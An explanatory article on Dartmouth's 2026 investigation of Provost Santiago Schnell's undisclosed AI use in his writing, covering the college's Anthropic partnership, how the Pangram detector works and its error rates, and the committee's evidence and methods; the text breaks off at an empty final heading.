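# The Dartmouth Committee's Investigation of Provost Santiago Schnell's Use of AI

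## Santiago Schnell and AI at Dartmouth before August 2026

Santiago Schnell is a mathematical biologist who was provost of Dartmouth College, an Ivy League university in New Hampshire, from July 2025 until October 2026. As provost, he was the chief academic officer, second to the president. In September 2026 Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, asked a committee of five to examine how Schnell had used artificial intelligence (AI) in his published writing. Software that estimates whether AI wrote a text had flagged some of his opinion pieces and research articles. Schnell responded in the student newspaper The Dartmouth's article *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) that he used AI to make writing more efficient and that it did not replace his own "intellectual judgment or authorship."

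In its report of 27 October, *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (Dartmouth College, 2026), the committee concluded that Schnell had used AI to materially alter his published work, broken publishers' rules on AI at least twice, and not been forthcoming about what he did. He resigned the next day.

### The provost and his office

Schnell grew up in Caracas, Venezuela. He earned a biology degree at the Universidad Simón Bolívar and a doctorate in mathematical biology at Oxford, then held posts at Oxford, the University of Michigan and the University of Notre Dame, where he became dean of the College of Science in 2021. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's profile *Humane Thinker* (2025) describes his belief in the "unity of knowledge," the idea that every discipline has something to offer on any problem. His best-known research concerns enzymes, the proteins that speed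 up chemical reactions in living things. The Dartmouth's *Mathematical biologist Santiago Schnell to serve as next provost* reports that he and the physicist Claudio Mendoza developed the Schnell-Mendoza equation, which gives the amount of starting material an enzyme has left to convert at any moment. He also worked on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA.

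Schnell was already publishing a great deal before ChatGPT appeared, so a long publication list is not in itself a sign of AI use in his case. When he became dean, over a year before ChatGPT's release, the University of Notre Dame credited him with more than 150 peer-reviewed articles. The Dartmouth committee counted at least 30 writings from his time as provost, with seven more listed as forthcoming. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes newspaper columns as well as research.

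Beilock described the job in *Announcing Dartmouth's Next Provost* as chief academic and budget officer. Schnell would oversee the graduate and professional schools, including medicine, engineering and business, and help shape a new school of Arts and Sciences. He would also hold faculty appointments in mathematics and at the Geisel School of Medicine, and the committee later assessed his conduct under Geisel's professionalism policy as well as the college's codes. He succeeded David Kotz, a computer scientist, who returned in September 2026 to chair the committee that investigated Schnell.

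The provost's office was already working on AI policy when Schnell arrived. In July 2024, under Kotz, James Dobson, a professor of English who directs the writing program, became special advisor to the provost on AI. His recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence at Dartmouth* (Dobson, 2025), are dated 30 June 2025, the day before Schnell took over. Dobson argued that the college needed a central AI role with a budget and real authority. He wanted the role placed in the Office of the Provost, under the provost's direct oversight, because the work would center on teaching and research. He also proposed a steering committee to develop campus-wide AI policies.

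### Dartmouth's partnership with Anthropic

John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop, which met on campus in the summer of 1956. College officials often cite this history. For the seventieth anniversary, the college scheduled a conference titled "What Must Remain Human?" for 29 to 31 October 2026. Schnell resigned on 28 October, the day before it was due to begin.

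Dobson made four key recommendations, including a corporate partnership with a major AI vendor. The college already ran its own chat service, Dartmouth Chat, which gave free but capped access to models from several companies and had about 4,400 active users by June 2025. Dobson reported that campus technology staff saw strong interest in a commercial platform to supplement it.

On 3 December 2025, Dartmouth announced an agreement to give students, faculty and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to Amazon Web Services tools for building the college's own AI applications (Dartmouth College, *Dartmouth Announces AI Partnership With Anthropic and AWS*, 2025). The agreement was nonexclusive, and the college continued to offer ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Dartmouth presented itself as the first Ivy League university to launch AI at institutional scale. In the announcement, Schnell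 said, "AI should strengthen, not short-circuit, human judgment and genuine learning."

Many of the faculty already doubted the benefits of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, before the deal existed. In May 2025 Dobson sent a survey to roughly 700 of them and received 292 replies, from which he estimated that about 60% of the faculty were hesitant and skeptical about its benefits and 10 to 15% were early adopters. The estimate may not represent the whole faculty, because most of those asked didn't reply and the survey apparently never reached the business school. Even so, about 60% of respondents thought it important for students to learn to use the technology effectively within five years.

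Some faculty also objected to the choice of Anthropic as a partner. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors who accused it of unlawfully downloading their books to train Claude. According to The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026), the works at issue included publications by more than 130 members of the Arts and Sciences faculty, including Beilock. Katie Hornstein, an art historian, asked whether the company's conduct mirrored the dishonesty that Dartmouth's honor code forbids. Aden Evens, of the English department, saw something "deeply wrong" in partnering with a company that had taken his colleagues' writing without acknowledgment.

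Other objections concerned how the college had made the decision. Matthew Garcia, a professor of Latin American studies, complained that administrators had not honored shared governance, the principle that faculty and administration run the college together. A spokesperson replied that Schnell had announced the partnership at a general faculty meeting on 10 November, where several professors gave their views. That reply addresses secrecy more than shared governance, because an announcement comes after a decision. Schnell said the deal had begun to make serious progress in July, his first month in office.

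In the fall of 2025, the college convened a Faculty Leadership Group on Artificial Intelligence. In Dartmouth College's *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI*, a letter introducing the sixteen members, Schnell asked the group to advise deans and senior leaders on where AI could help and where the college should hold back. Mary Coffey, another art historian, told the student newspaper that the group learned of the partnership only after the decision and had only helped shape the message. Her account is secondhand, from members she did not name, and the members the newspaper contacted did not reply.

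Schnell defended the deal at a panel in 2026. According to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, faculty members interrupted him to complain that the administration had been opaque and was pushing AI into classrooms against their wishes. He assured them that nobody had to use AI in teaching. He also pointed out that the company had settled the lawsuit and that no court had formally found it guilty. Some faculty supported the partnership, including Sean Westwood, a government professor who does research with and about AI. He thought it would be irresponsible to pretend that students' future jobs would not require the technology.

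### Models, prompts, logs and accounts

Claude and ChatGPT are large language models (LLMs), programs that use statistical patterns extracted from an enormous amount of text to produce new text piece by piece, each piece a plausible continuation of what came before. Further training makes them respond usefully to instructions. A prompt is the instruction or question that a user types. It can be a single line, or it can come with a whole manuscript to revise. The committee quotes one of Schnell's prompts to Claude, which began, "We need to make some revisions to figure 5."

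A user can copy a model's text or code into a document, and the published page may not show where it came from. This makes the chat log important evidence in a dispute over authorship. The log stores the prompts and replies, often with the files that the user uploaded. To find out how much of a reply the author kept, an investigator has to compare the log with successive drafts or the published text.

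Who can obtain a chat log depends on the type of account. An employer provides and controls an enterprise account. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* says that the organization's designated account owner can request an export, which may contain members' conversations, uploaded files and patterns of use. An employer cannot do this with a personal account, which belongs to the individual, but users can request a download of their own chat history from the settings menu, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. An employer who wants personal logs therefore has to ask the user for them. The committee reports that it asked Schnell for his and did not get them.

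Dartmouth College's *Electronic Communications* (2016) treats employees' electronic communications on college accounts as the college's property. A later policy, described in Dartmouth College's *Dartmouth Announces Policy on Accessing Electronic Data* (2019), limits access to that data. Officials may open a user's data only with authorization and for a legitimate institutional need, such as an emergency or a possible violation of law or college policy, and they must make reasonable efforts to notify the user. The policy also provides for an oversight committee, appointed by the provost, to review such cases.

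Even with that access, an enterprise log is an incomplete record of one person's AI use. Dartmouth College's *Claude Getting Started for Students* explains that anyone who had opened a personal Claude account with a Dartmouth address before 25 January 2026 could keep it and switch between it and the enterprise account. Claude also has an "Incognito" mode that, according to a Dartmouth College list of approved tools, does not save conversations. Dartmouth Chat is a separate system, and Dartmouth College's *Dartmouth Chat FAQs* states that the technology office keeps no logs of prompts beyond what the service needs to maintain a session. The college announced campus-wide Claude in December 2025, so its enterprise logs probably hold little or nothing from Schnell's first five months as provost, which the committee's charge covered.

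### Why publishers ask about AI

Disclosure here means an author's statement to a publisher or to readers of how AI was used in a piece. An author may ask an LLM to correct spelling and grammar and accept the changes one at a time, or ask it to smooth sentences, rewrite a paragraph to make its argument clearer, write a new paragraph from rough notes, or draft a complete piece on a topic. In scientific work, the model can also write and debug the code behind an analysis, draw figures, or critique a paper before it goes to a referee. Dobson found that some Dartmouth faculty used these tools to search for existing scholarship, help with literature reviews, format references, and organize and revise their papers. In 2025, almost 60% of those who answered his survey had not used generative AI in their research or creative work.

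Cases in the middle of this range are hard to classify. Asked to "improve the writing", an AI can move a few commas or rewrite almost every sentence, and an author might honestly call either one editing. Publishers set different limits. Some bar AI-written text outright, while others allow a lot of help as long as the author declares it.

In May 2026 guidance titled *Generative AI*, Dartmouth's technology office advised staff and faculty to note the role of AI whenever it "materially contributes" to research, code, written work or analysis. According to the guidance, this helps other people reproduce the work and colleagues evaluate it, and protects the author if someone later raises a question of academic integrity. The guidance also warns that AI systems can invent citations and write code with subtle faults, so a journal's editors and reviewers have a practical reason to want to know where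 a model was used. A newspaper has a somewhat different reason. Few readers of an opinion column will try to reproduce anything, but they take the byline as a sign that the person named thought the argument through and chose the words.

The guidance was advisory, and the technology office called it "general best practices." It told authors to check for specific disclosure requirements before publishing or submitting anything, and to use the college's enterprise accounts for work rather than personal ones. The college was stricter with students. Since July 2024, its default had been that they "may not use GenAI tools for coursework unless expressly permitted."

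Some people on campus noticed the difference. The Dartmouth's *‘Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer’* (2026) reported reactions to the guidance in May, three months before anyone publicly questioned the provost's writing. Tim Tregubov, who teaches computer science, said that professors who expect students not to use AI should not grade their homework with it. Theo Chan, a first-year student who helped teach a programming course, said that if faculty required students to say when they used AI, "I think they should too." A spokesperson for the college declined to comment.

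## August and September 2026: AI detectors flag the provost's writing

On 26 August 2026 the news website Semafor published the results of running a month of guest opinion columns through Pangram, an AI detector that works from the text alone. One of the columns was Schnell's. The Dartmouth then ran the same detector on more of his work and published what it found on 21 September, four days before Beilock convened the committee.

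### Semafor's test

Semafor's article followed a dispute over another column, a Wall Street Journal piece by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 25 August, Druckenmiller defended having used AI to write it. "I write everything using AI now," he told one reporter. Pangram gave his column a score of 100%.

In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) counted 310 guest columns over the previous month in the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post. Pangram labeled ten as AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated. The 310 appear to be all the guest columns the three papers published that month rather than a sample, because Albergotti treats the remaining 260 as everyone else who published one. Semafor posted its method and code in a public repository.

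Schnell's column, which the Post ran on 9 August, argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. Pangram scored the column as 100% AI-generated. Some later accounts give the figure as "at least 80%" because Pangram labels a text as AI once it classifies more than about 80% of it as AI-generated. *Dartmouth Provost’s ‘AI Dependency’ Sparks Backlash* (Palmer, 2026) correctly gives 80% as the minimum for the group of ten flagged columns and 100% for Schnell's. The Floating Continent's blog post *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026) counts 50 columns that "appeared to be written by LLMs", but this combines the ten with 40 that Pangram marked as only partly AI-generated.

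Schnell told Semafor that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. He added that the Post had put the piece through several rounds of edits, and that there was evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers of English like him. The first point doesn't help him much. If the Post's editors had changed a lot by hand, the score should have dropped, but it stayed at 100%. Either the edits were light or Pangram is not very sensitive to human changes in text that it otherwise classifies as AI. His second point is harder to settle, but the student newspaper's test helped in assessing it.

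### The Dartmouth's test

Alex Klee and Isabela Pierry, reporters for The Dartmouth, reviewed Schnell's publications from before and after the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found a median "AI-written" share of 96% for the academic articles and opinion pieces he published in 2026. According to Palmer, there were nine of these works, including the Post column and two papers about mathematics. That is less than a third of the writings the committee later had to consider.

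The median of nine scores is the fifth when they are put in order, so a median of 96% means at least five of the works scored 96% or higher. The other four scored 96% or lower, and the median doesn't show how low. Palmer's summary, that Schnell's work was 96% AI-written "across the nine professional articles", sounds like a figure for all the text combined, which is a different quantity. The Floating Continent describes all nine as almost entirely LLM-generated, which may be true but doesn't follow from the median.

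According to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), an Associated Press story, the newspaper's test rated his work from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. Comparing his older and newer writing is more informative than the 96% figure, because the author is the same. Schnell, a native Spanish speaker, was already writing mathematical biology in English before 2022. If Pangram were simply mistaking his English for a machine's, it should have flagged that earlier work too.

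### How Pangram classifies a text

A plagiarism checker looks for an original that the author copied. An LLM produces new text each time, so an AI detector has no original to find. Pangram looks for patterns in the text instead, roughly as follows.

1. The company collects two sets of documents, one by people and one by AI models, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The Dartmouth describes the network as itself a kind of large language model.
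2. A user submits a text. The software divides it into overlapping stretches, or windows, so that it can pick out an AI-written passage inside a longer human one.
3. The network rates each window by how closely it resembles the AI examples from training. A rating above a cutoff counts as AI.
4. The software combines the windows into a percentage for the whole text and an overall label such as human, AI or a mixture. It reports its confidence in the result separately.

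A score of 96% therefore means that Pangram classified about 96% of the text as AI, or about 960 words of a 1,000-word article. It is not the probability that AI wrote the article. ChatGPT did not necessarily produce all 960 words, because a window can count as AI even if it includes some of the author's own sentences. The score also doesn't show who had the ideas or checked the facts.

The amount of text submitted also affects the result. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports testing an old essay after a reader accused him of using AI in it. Pangram scored a section of about 300 words as 100% AI, but scored the entire essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, both with high confidence. He could then split the section into smaller pieces that Pangram classified as human. deBoer says that no LLM wrote or edited anything he publishes, but the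 results for the section and the full essay contradict each other whether or not that is true. Warner (2026), an Inside Higher Ed columnist who was highly critical of Schnell, similarly concedes in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee* that small changes to a text can move it from 100% AI to 100% human.

deBoer's false alarm disappeared when he submitted the complete essay, which suggests that results for short extracts deserve less trust than results for complete works. A newspaper column is much shorter than 5,000 words, though, and one column's score could be more fragile than a number like 100% makes it look. Consistent results across several works are better protected against this particular problem.

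### Pangram's error rates

AI detectors can label human writing as AI-written (a false positive) or pass AI-written text as human (a false negative). Lowering the cutoff for flagging text catches more AI writing but also flags more human writing by mistake.

The Dartmouth's headline called Pangram a "near-zero error" detector. The phrase comes from an audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the university's Becker Friedman Institute for economics research, summarizes the audit. Jabarian and Imas tested each detector first at the cutoff that best separated human from AI text, then at cutoffs set by how many errors a school or employer would tolerate. Pangram had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives on their test texts. It remained accurate across different AI models and largely so on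 passages under 50 words. Some open-source detectors labeled as much as 78% of human text as AI.

A Pangram spokesperson told Semafor that the detector's false positive rate is 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Semafor also found the detector very accurate in informal testing. Verifying a rate that low would take tens of thousands of texts known to be written by humans, and the independent checks are much smaller.

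Most of those checks use writing from before ChatGPT, on the reasonable assumption that people wrote nearly all of it. In the blog post *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher of a digital communication course reports testing 278 old student reading responses, all of which Pangram rated as human. If the false positive rate were 1%, this result would occur only about 6% of the time, so the rate for this kind of writing is probably below 1%. The test can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.01%, because a sample this size would likely produce no false positives at either rate.

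#### Lightly edited text

These error rates assume that a text was written either by a human or by AI, but Schnell said that he wrote a draft and the model improved it. A study of published abstracts, quoted in Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors*, found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, while GPTZero, a competing detector, flagged 38 to 49%.

These results may not be errors, because AI did change the text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, which used a related model called Open Pangram, interprets a positive result to mean that AI either wrote or substantially edited the text. By that definition, Pangram could be right about Schnell's column even if he is telling the truth about having drafted it. The result is misleading if readers take "AI-written" to mean that a person typed a request and published the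 reply.

In August, Pangram flagged an op-ed by another professor, Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley. The op-ed, published on 15 August, argued that the university admits students who can't do middle school math. According to The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, she said that AI had only edited the piece and that 80 hours of the work were her own. A detector's score can't confirm or refute her account or Schnell's.

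The same study of abstracts also found that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI rewrites after treatment with a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to such tools, and the results may differ because the studies used different humanizers or different kinds of text. Either way, a low score is weak evidence that a writer did not use AI, both for Semafor's 260 unflagged columns and for any of Schnell's works that scored lower.

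#### Writers whose first language is not English

Schnell's claim of bias has some basis. Semafor cites Stanford research suggesting that detectors sometimes flag work by people whose first language isn't English. But detectors differ greatly, so a result for one doesn't necessarily apply to another. Collins, an ethics professor who used Pangram on student essays, points out in *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized* (2026) that the studies she knew of that found detectors badly flawed had not included Pangram.

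*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about Pangram. An author in the Pan African Review had argued that detectors are biased against African writers, who learn to write careful, grammatical English. The blogger Cremieux tested Pangram on 150 articles that the journal published before 2024, and it flagged none of them. This is evidence against a large bias, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate would also flag none of the 150 more than a fifth of the time. The sample also provides little evidence about writers from Spanish-speaking countries.

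Whitcomb also objects that Pangram's developers may have included the old articles in the training data as examples of human writing, which would make them easier to classify correctly than new work. The same objection applies to Schnell's older papers, which had been in print for years. It weakens the comparison between his earlier and later writing, though it would take a lot of overlap with the training data to explain the entire difference.

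Non-native speakers can also get flagged because they have more reason to ask an LLM to correct their English. The detector is then detecting real AI use, though of a kind many people would consider harmless. For Schnell, this explanation is more plausible than pure misclassification, since he said he used AI for language and clarity. It would explain a high score but wouldn't show how much AI changed his writing.

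### False positives among 310 columns

If people had written all 310 of Semafor's columns without AI, and Pangram had the same small chance of wrongly labeling each one, the expected number of false positives would be 310 times that chance.

| False positive rate | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 27% |
| 0.01% (Pangram's figure) | 0.031 | 3% |

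Pangram labeled ten columns as AI. At an error rate of 1%, about three of the ten could be mistakes, so without other evidence, any one of them would have roughly a 30% chance of being human-written. The label alone would then be far too weak a basis for an accusation. The chance falls to about 3% at an error rate of 0.1%, and to about 0.3% at Pangram's own figure. A small difference in the error rate can therefore decide whether a list of names is reliable. The calculation doesn't cover the 40 columns labeled partly AI-generated, because the error rate for the AI label may not hold for that looser label.

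Readers usually know something about the writer besides the detector's result. Palmer reports that 65% of the chief academic officers in a 2026 Inside Higher Ed survey used AI to draft communications to faculty, staff or students. Writing publications is a different use, but the figure makes AI use by a provost unsurprising even before a test. Schnell said he used ChatGPT for the Post column, so it can't be a false positive in the strict sense of a text written without AI. It was still unclear how much ChatGPT had contributed.

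### Several flagged works by one author

At least five of Schnell's 2026 works scored 96% or more. Multiplying the false positive rates for these works is valid only if the tests are independent. If they are, and the rate is 1%, the chance that five given works are all false positives would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion.

The multiplication is wrong because the tests are not independent. The same person wrote the works, probably with the same habits of phrasing, and the same detector checked them all. If Pangram always mistook the style of one writer in 1,000 for AI and never erred with anyone else, its average error rate across writers would be 0.1%, but it would flag every work by that one writer. Additional flags would then be no more evidence against that person than the first flag alone.

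Real errors probably fall between these extremes. The blog post *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations* (2026) lists non-native speakers, neurodivergent writers and people with highly formulaic assignments among the writers detectors are more likely to flag falsely. It also calculates that, at an error rate of 0.02%, someone who publishes every week has about a 1% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and someone who publishes every weekday has about a 5% chance. Those figures assume that errors are independent, so the actual risk is lower for most writers and higher for a few. Accumulated false alarms could explain an occasional flag in the work of someone as productive as Schnell, but not high scores for most of what he published in 2026.

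Schnell's older papers are evidence against a persistent misreading of his style. If Pangram consistently mistook his style for AI writing, it would have flagged his work from before November 2022 as well. Something in the text changed afterward. The Floating Continent suggests that people may pick up the verbal tics of LLMs by reading so much AI text, and this could raise anyone's score a little. But Schnell has said that he regularly uses AI to improve his prose, which is a simpler explanation.

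The two investigations also differ in how they chose what to test. Semafor searched 310 columns and reported the ones that stood out, a method that tends to turn up any false positives. The Dartmouth started with a named author and tested the rest of his work. Apart from the Post column, it did not pick pieces because they had already scored high, so its test was a check on Semafor's result, even though it used the same detector on the same author.

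### AI editing, AI drafting and breach of a rule

The tests support the conclusion that AI substantially shaped the wording of much of what Schnell published in 2026. Several works scored high, his earlier writing looks different, and he acknowledged using AI. However, he told The Dartmouth that calling the Post column "100% AI-written" was not accurate. Pangram also gave a score of 100% to the email in which he first explained his use of AI, and he again said that AI had reworded his own draft.

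The scores can't settle whether AI drafted the works. An author might write 800 words and ask ChatGPT to improve every paragraph, or might give it a one-line prompt and publish the reply. The two texts could look much the same to a detector, which analyzes only the final wording. Druckenmiller, who said he writes everything with AI, and Schnell, who said he used it to refine his own essay, both got 100%. Warner thinks the scores suggest that Schnell may have gone as far as "fully automated text production." He may be right, but a score of 100% is not good evidence for it, because the same detector flags most abstracts that AI has only lightly edited.

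A breach depends on the publisher's rule as well as on what the author did. Albergotti reports three different positions at the newspapers in Semafor's test. The Times prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays." Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, asked whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software." A column that scored 100% could be acceptable at the Journal and still break the Post's rule. Under a rule as strict as the Post's, the difference between drafting and editing hardly matters, and Schnell's statement that he used ChatGPT to refine his arguments is better evidence of a breach than Pangram's results.

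A detector score is even less conclusive for research articles, because it doesn't show whether a journal required the author to declare AI use or whether the author did so in a letter to the editor. Someone has to check the journal's policy, the submission, and any drafts and chat logs. The committee that Dartmouth College convened on 25 September did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to determine how Schnell had used AI.

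## September and October 2026: how the committee worked and what it lacked

Beilock announced the review four days after the student newspaper's article. On 29 September Palmer reported that some students and faculty wanted Schnell fired and saw a double standard in the college's AI rules. According to *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026), they thought Schnell had violated the honor code, which requires students to acknowledge generative AI in their coursework. Palmer presents the committee as Beilock's response to this outcry.

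On 22 September, the day after the article appeared, Schnell emailed the president to explain why one of his journal papers carried no AI disclosure. Three days later she sent the campus a message titled "A Review and a Community Conversation on AI." For the review, she wanted his AI use "measured against the criteria of the publications" to which he had submitted his work. The conversation took place in October, when nearly 400 people came to a hotel ballroom in Hanover to discuss AI in higher education.

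The committee's formal charge was broader than that. According to the report that Dartmouth College published, Beilock asked four questions about what Schnell had published since July 2025:

1. Did he follow his publishers' rules on using and disclosing AI?
2. How did he use AI in this writing?
3. Was he honest about it?
4. Would his use of AI violate Dartmouth policy?

The critics on campus cared most about the fourth question because they complained that the college held students to a stricter standard. The committee answered it by comparing Schnell's conduct with Dartmouth's policies. It did not open a disciplinary case or follow the college's procedures for handling complaints under those policies, and it recommended no punishment.

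Beilock asked for answers by 21 October, which gave the committee 26 days. Its report is dated 27 October, six days late. The committee said a complete review was impossible in the time it had. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces in the period under review and listed seven more as forthcoming, so meeting the deadline would have meant finishing more than one a day. For each piece, someone would have had to find the publisher's rule in force when he submitted it, check for a disclosure, and trace how he had written it.

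### The five members

David Kotz, the chair, is a computer science professor who preceded Schnell as provost. Hany Farid, from the same department, is known for research on detecting manipulated images and video. Peter Orner directs the creative writing program, and Lindsay Whaley chairs the linguistics department. The fifth member, Odette Harris, is a Dartmouth trustee and a professor at Stanford's medical school, where she holds a chair in spinal cord injury medicine.

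The committee had useful expertise for a dispute about computing and writing, but none of its five members works in Schnell's field, mathematical biology. That matters somewhat when judging whether an edit to a technical argument was substantive, though it matters little when checking whether a paper contains a disclosure.

Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock's message of 28 October, calls the committee "independent, faculty-led." It was less independent than a law firm or a panel from other universities would have been, because Beilock chose the members, set the questions and the deadline, and received the report. A finding against Schnell would also reflect on her judgment. She had announced his appointment in a campus message that, The Dartmouth reported, quoted the search committee's chair saying he "won us over from day one." But once people were calling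 for his firing, a quick finding against him could also have been convenient for her. The committee's conclusions make a whitewash implausible, but they can't rule out pressure to find against him. No public evidence suggests that Beilock applied any.

Kotz's position is awkward because people may suspect a former provost of wanting his successor to look bad, or of comparing everything the successor does with his own record. One argument for choosing him was that he knew the office and the college's policies. He had also planned a year's sabbatical after stepping down, so he probably had little to do with the decisions made under Schnell. He was not a known opponent of AI either. The Dartmouth's *College encourages professors to establish GenAI guidelines* (2023) reports that, as provost, he encouraged professors to set their own rules for generative AI in their courses and avoided "blanket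 and broad policies." Still, choosing a chair who had never been provost would have avoided these suspicions.

Harris, a trustee who works at another university, was probably the member with the least to fear from President Beilock, who answers to the board. But Harris was not an outsider, because trustees are responsible for the college's interests, including its reputation. The other four members were Dartmouth professors examining their own chief academic officer. If he had remained provost after the review, they would have continued to work under him.

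This matters more for some findings than for others. Anyone can look up a journal's policy and see whether a published paper mentions AI. Judgments about honesty, or about whether someone "fell short" of a professional standard, depend more on who makes them. A reader who distrusts the committee's membership therefore has more reason to doubt its answers to the third and fourth questions than its answer to the first.

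### How the committee chose what to examine

The committee narrowed the list in two steps. It first kept only pieces that Schnell had published as sole or lead author since joining Dartmouth, and in which AI use and a possible violation "could be readily ascertained." This removed the seven forthcoming pieces, whose disclosures he could still correct, and any paper on which he was a minor coauthor. Excluding those coauthored papers was fair to him, since a minor coauthor may not know how a colleague produced the text.

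Within that group, the committee concentrated on pieces that met three conditions:

- The publisher had a rule, at the time of submission, that barred AI or required authors to disclose it.
- Schnell's own communications, or the logs of his enterprise Claude account, indicated that he had used AI to edit the work.
- The published piece had no AI disclosure, or an incomplete one.

A piece that meets all three conditions is a breach if the rule covered the kind of help he had received and he had not disclosed that help to the editors some other way. The committee reported violations in "at least two instances." Because the conditions picked out pieces likely to contain violations, this count can't be used to estimate how common violations were across his work.

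Suppose two provosts each publish 30 pieces. One breaks a publisher's rule in two of them, both times using the college's Claude account. The other breaks the rules in 25, using the college's account for two and a personal account for 23. The committee's method could find the same two breaches in both cases. If Schnell published exactly 30 pieces, two breaches mean that he broke a rule in at least about 7% of them. They don't show how much higher the rate could be, though it can't exceed the share of pieces whose publishers had rules.

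The third condition also excluded evidence that could have helped Schnell. If he had written full disclosures for ten other papers, none of those papers would have met the condition. Yet they would be relevant to whether he habitually ignored the rules or slipped twice.

The selected pieces are also unlikely to be typical of how he used AI. The second condition favors work that left a trace in a college system. The Concord Monitor (2025) quoted the college's December 2025 announcement as saying that students, faculty and staff "will gain access" to Claude, so the enterprise logs may start later than the announcement. Some journal articles published in the summer and fall of 2025 probably date from his time at Notre Dame, since peer review and production often take months. A piece he wrote with ChatGPT on a personal account could meet the condition only if he had mentioned the AI use somewhere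 the committee could find it, as he did for the Washington Post column.

A random sample of, say, ten pieces would in principle have avoided the bias, but the committee would have had no chat logs for many of them. It might have found two breaches and been unable to judge the other eight pieces. With under four weeks to work, it made sense to examine pieces that had records. That approach could establish whether Schnell had broken any rules, but not how often.

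### What each kind of record can show

The committee worked mainly from the logs of Schnell's enterprise Claude account, his emails, and his work laptop. It lacked the logs of his personal AI accounts and an interview with him.

| Record | Who controls it | What it can show | Obtained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Claude logs | The college | His prompts and uploaded files, and Claude's replies | Yes |
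| Emails about his AI use | The college and the recipients | What he told other people, and when | Yes |
| Work laptop | The college, which issued it | Saved drafts, downloaded files, traces of websites visited | Yes |
| Logs of personal AI accounts | Schnell and the AI company | The same as the enterprise logs, for work done outside the college's system | No |
| Interview | Schnell | His reasons, his understanding of the rules, what he accepted or rejected | No |

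The college could get everything in the first three rows without much help from Schnell because it owned the laptop, administered the Claude accounts, and treated email on its system as its own property. It needed his consent to get the two missing items. His cooperation in handing over the laptop is weak evidence of how open he was willing to be, because an employee can hardly refuse to return an employer's computer.

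#### The enterprise logs

Chat logs are the most direct evidence of how someone used an AI model. They record the user's exact requests, so an investigator can tell "correct my grammar" from "write the introduction." Since the college's export can include uploaded files, the committee could also compare what Schnell gave Claude with what Claude returned and what he published.

Other records on the enterprise system can also help date AI-assisted work, even for someone who never reads the chats. In May 2026 The Dartmouth (2026) examined three Claude projects that a former assistant director of social media had posted on the college's portal. A project can hold a "knowledge base" of prompts and files that other members with access can use in their own chats. The newspaper could see the projects' titles, such as "Dartmouth Social Caption Writer," and the month she last edited each one.

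The enterprise logs covered Claude but not ChatGPT, which Schnell had publicly said he used for the Post column. The lack of a log for an article therefore doesn't show that its author wrote it without AI.

Oversight was also a problem because the provost appoints the committee that reviews access to users' data, and in this case the college was opening the provost's own data.

#### The emails

The emails record what Schnell said about his AI use, which may differ from what he did. They include his message to Beilock on 22 September and one he sent to a journal on 6 October, during the review. He wrote both after the controversy had begun and had an obvious interest in how they read. An admission in such an email is strong evidence, because people seldom invent facts that damage them, but a claim that the AI help was minor needs independent support.

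This makes the emails most useful alongside the college's logs. If an author tells an editor that he used one AI tool, and the logs show that he also used another, people can see the discrepancy without relying on anyone's impression of his character.

#### The laptop

A person's computer mostly doesn't keep a record of what they did on a web service like ChatGPT or Claude. When someone types a prompt into a browser, the browser sends it to the company's servers, where the model runs. The reply comes back to the screen, and the company stores the conversation under the user's account, which is why the same chat appears when the user signs in on a phone. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, writes that OpenAI has reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT transcripts by hand, which they could not do if the transcripts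 existed only on users' machines.

The laptop may still hold traces of AI use. The browser's history can list visits to a chatbot's site with dates and times, although the user can clear it. Files the model produced may be in the downloads folder. The drafts would probably be the most valuable material. If a word processor saved successive versions of a column, and nearly every sentence changed at once between two of them, that would suggest the author had pasted in a rewritten text. The change wouldn't show what he had asked for, or whether an AI model or an editor had done the rewriting.

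If Schnell was still signed in to a personal account on the laptop, the inspectors might have been able to open his chats. But owning a computer doesn't give an employer the right to read everything an employee keeps on another company's servers, and the committee asked him for the logs. If he wrote a column on a home computer or a phone, the work laptop might contain nothing about it.

The committee's report describes the journal article in more detail than any other case. For that case, it relies on the Claude logs and Schnell's emails and cites nothing from the laptop.

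### The missing logs and the missing interview

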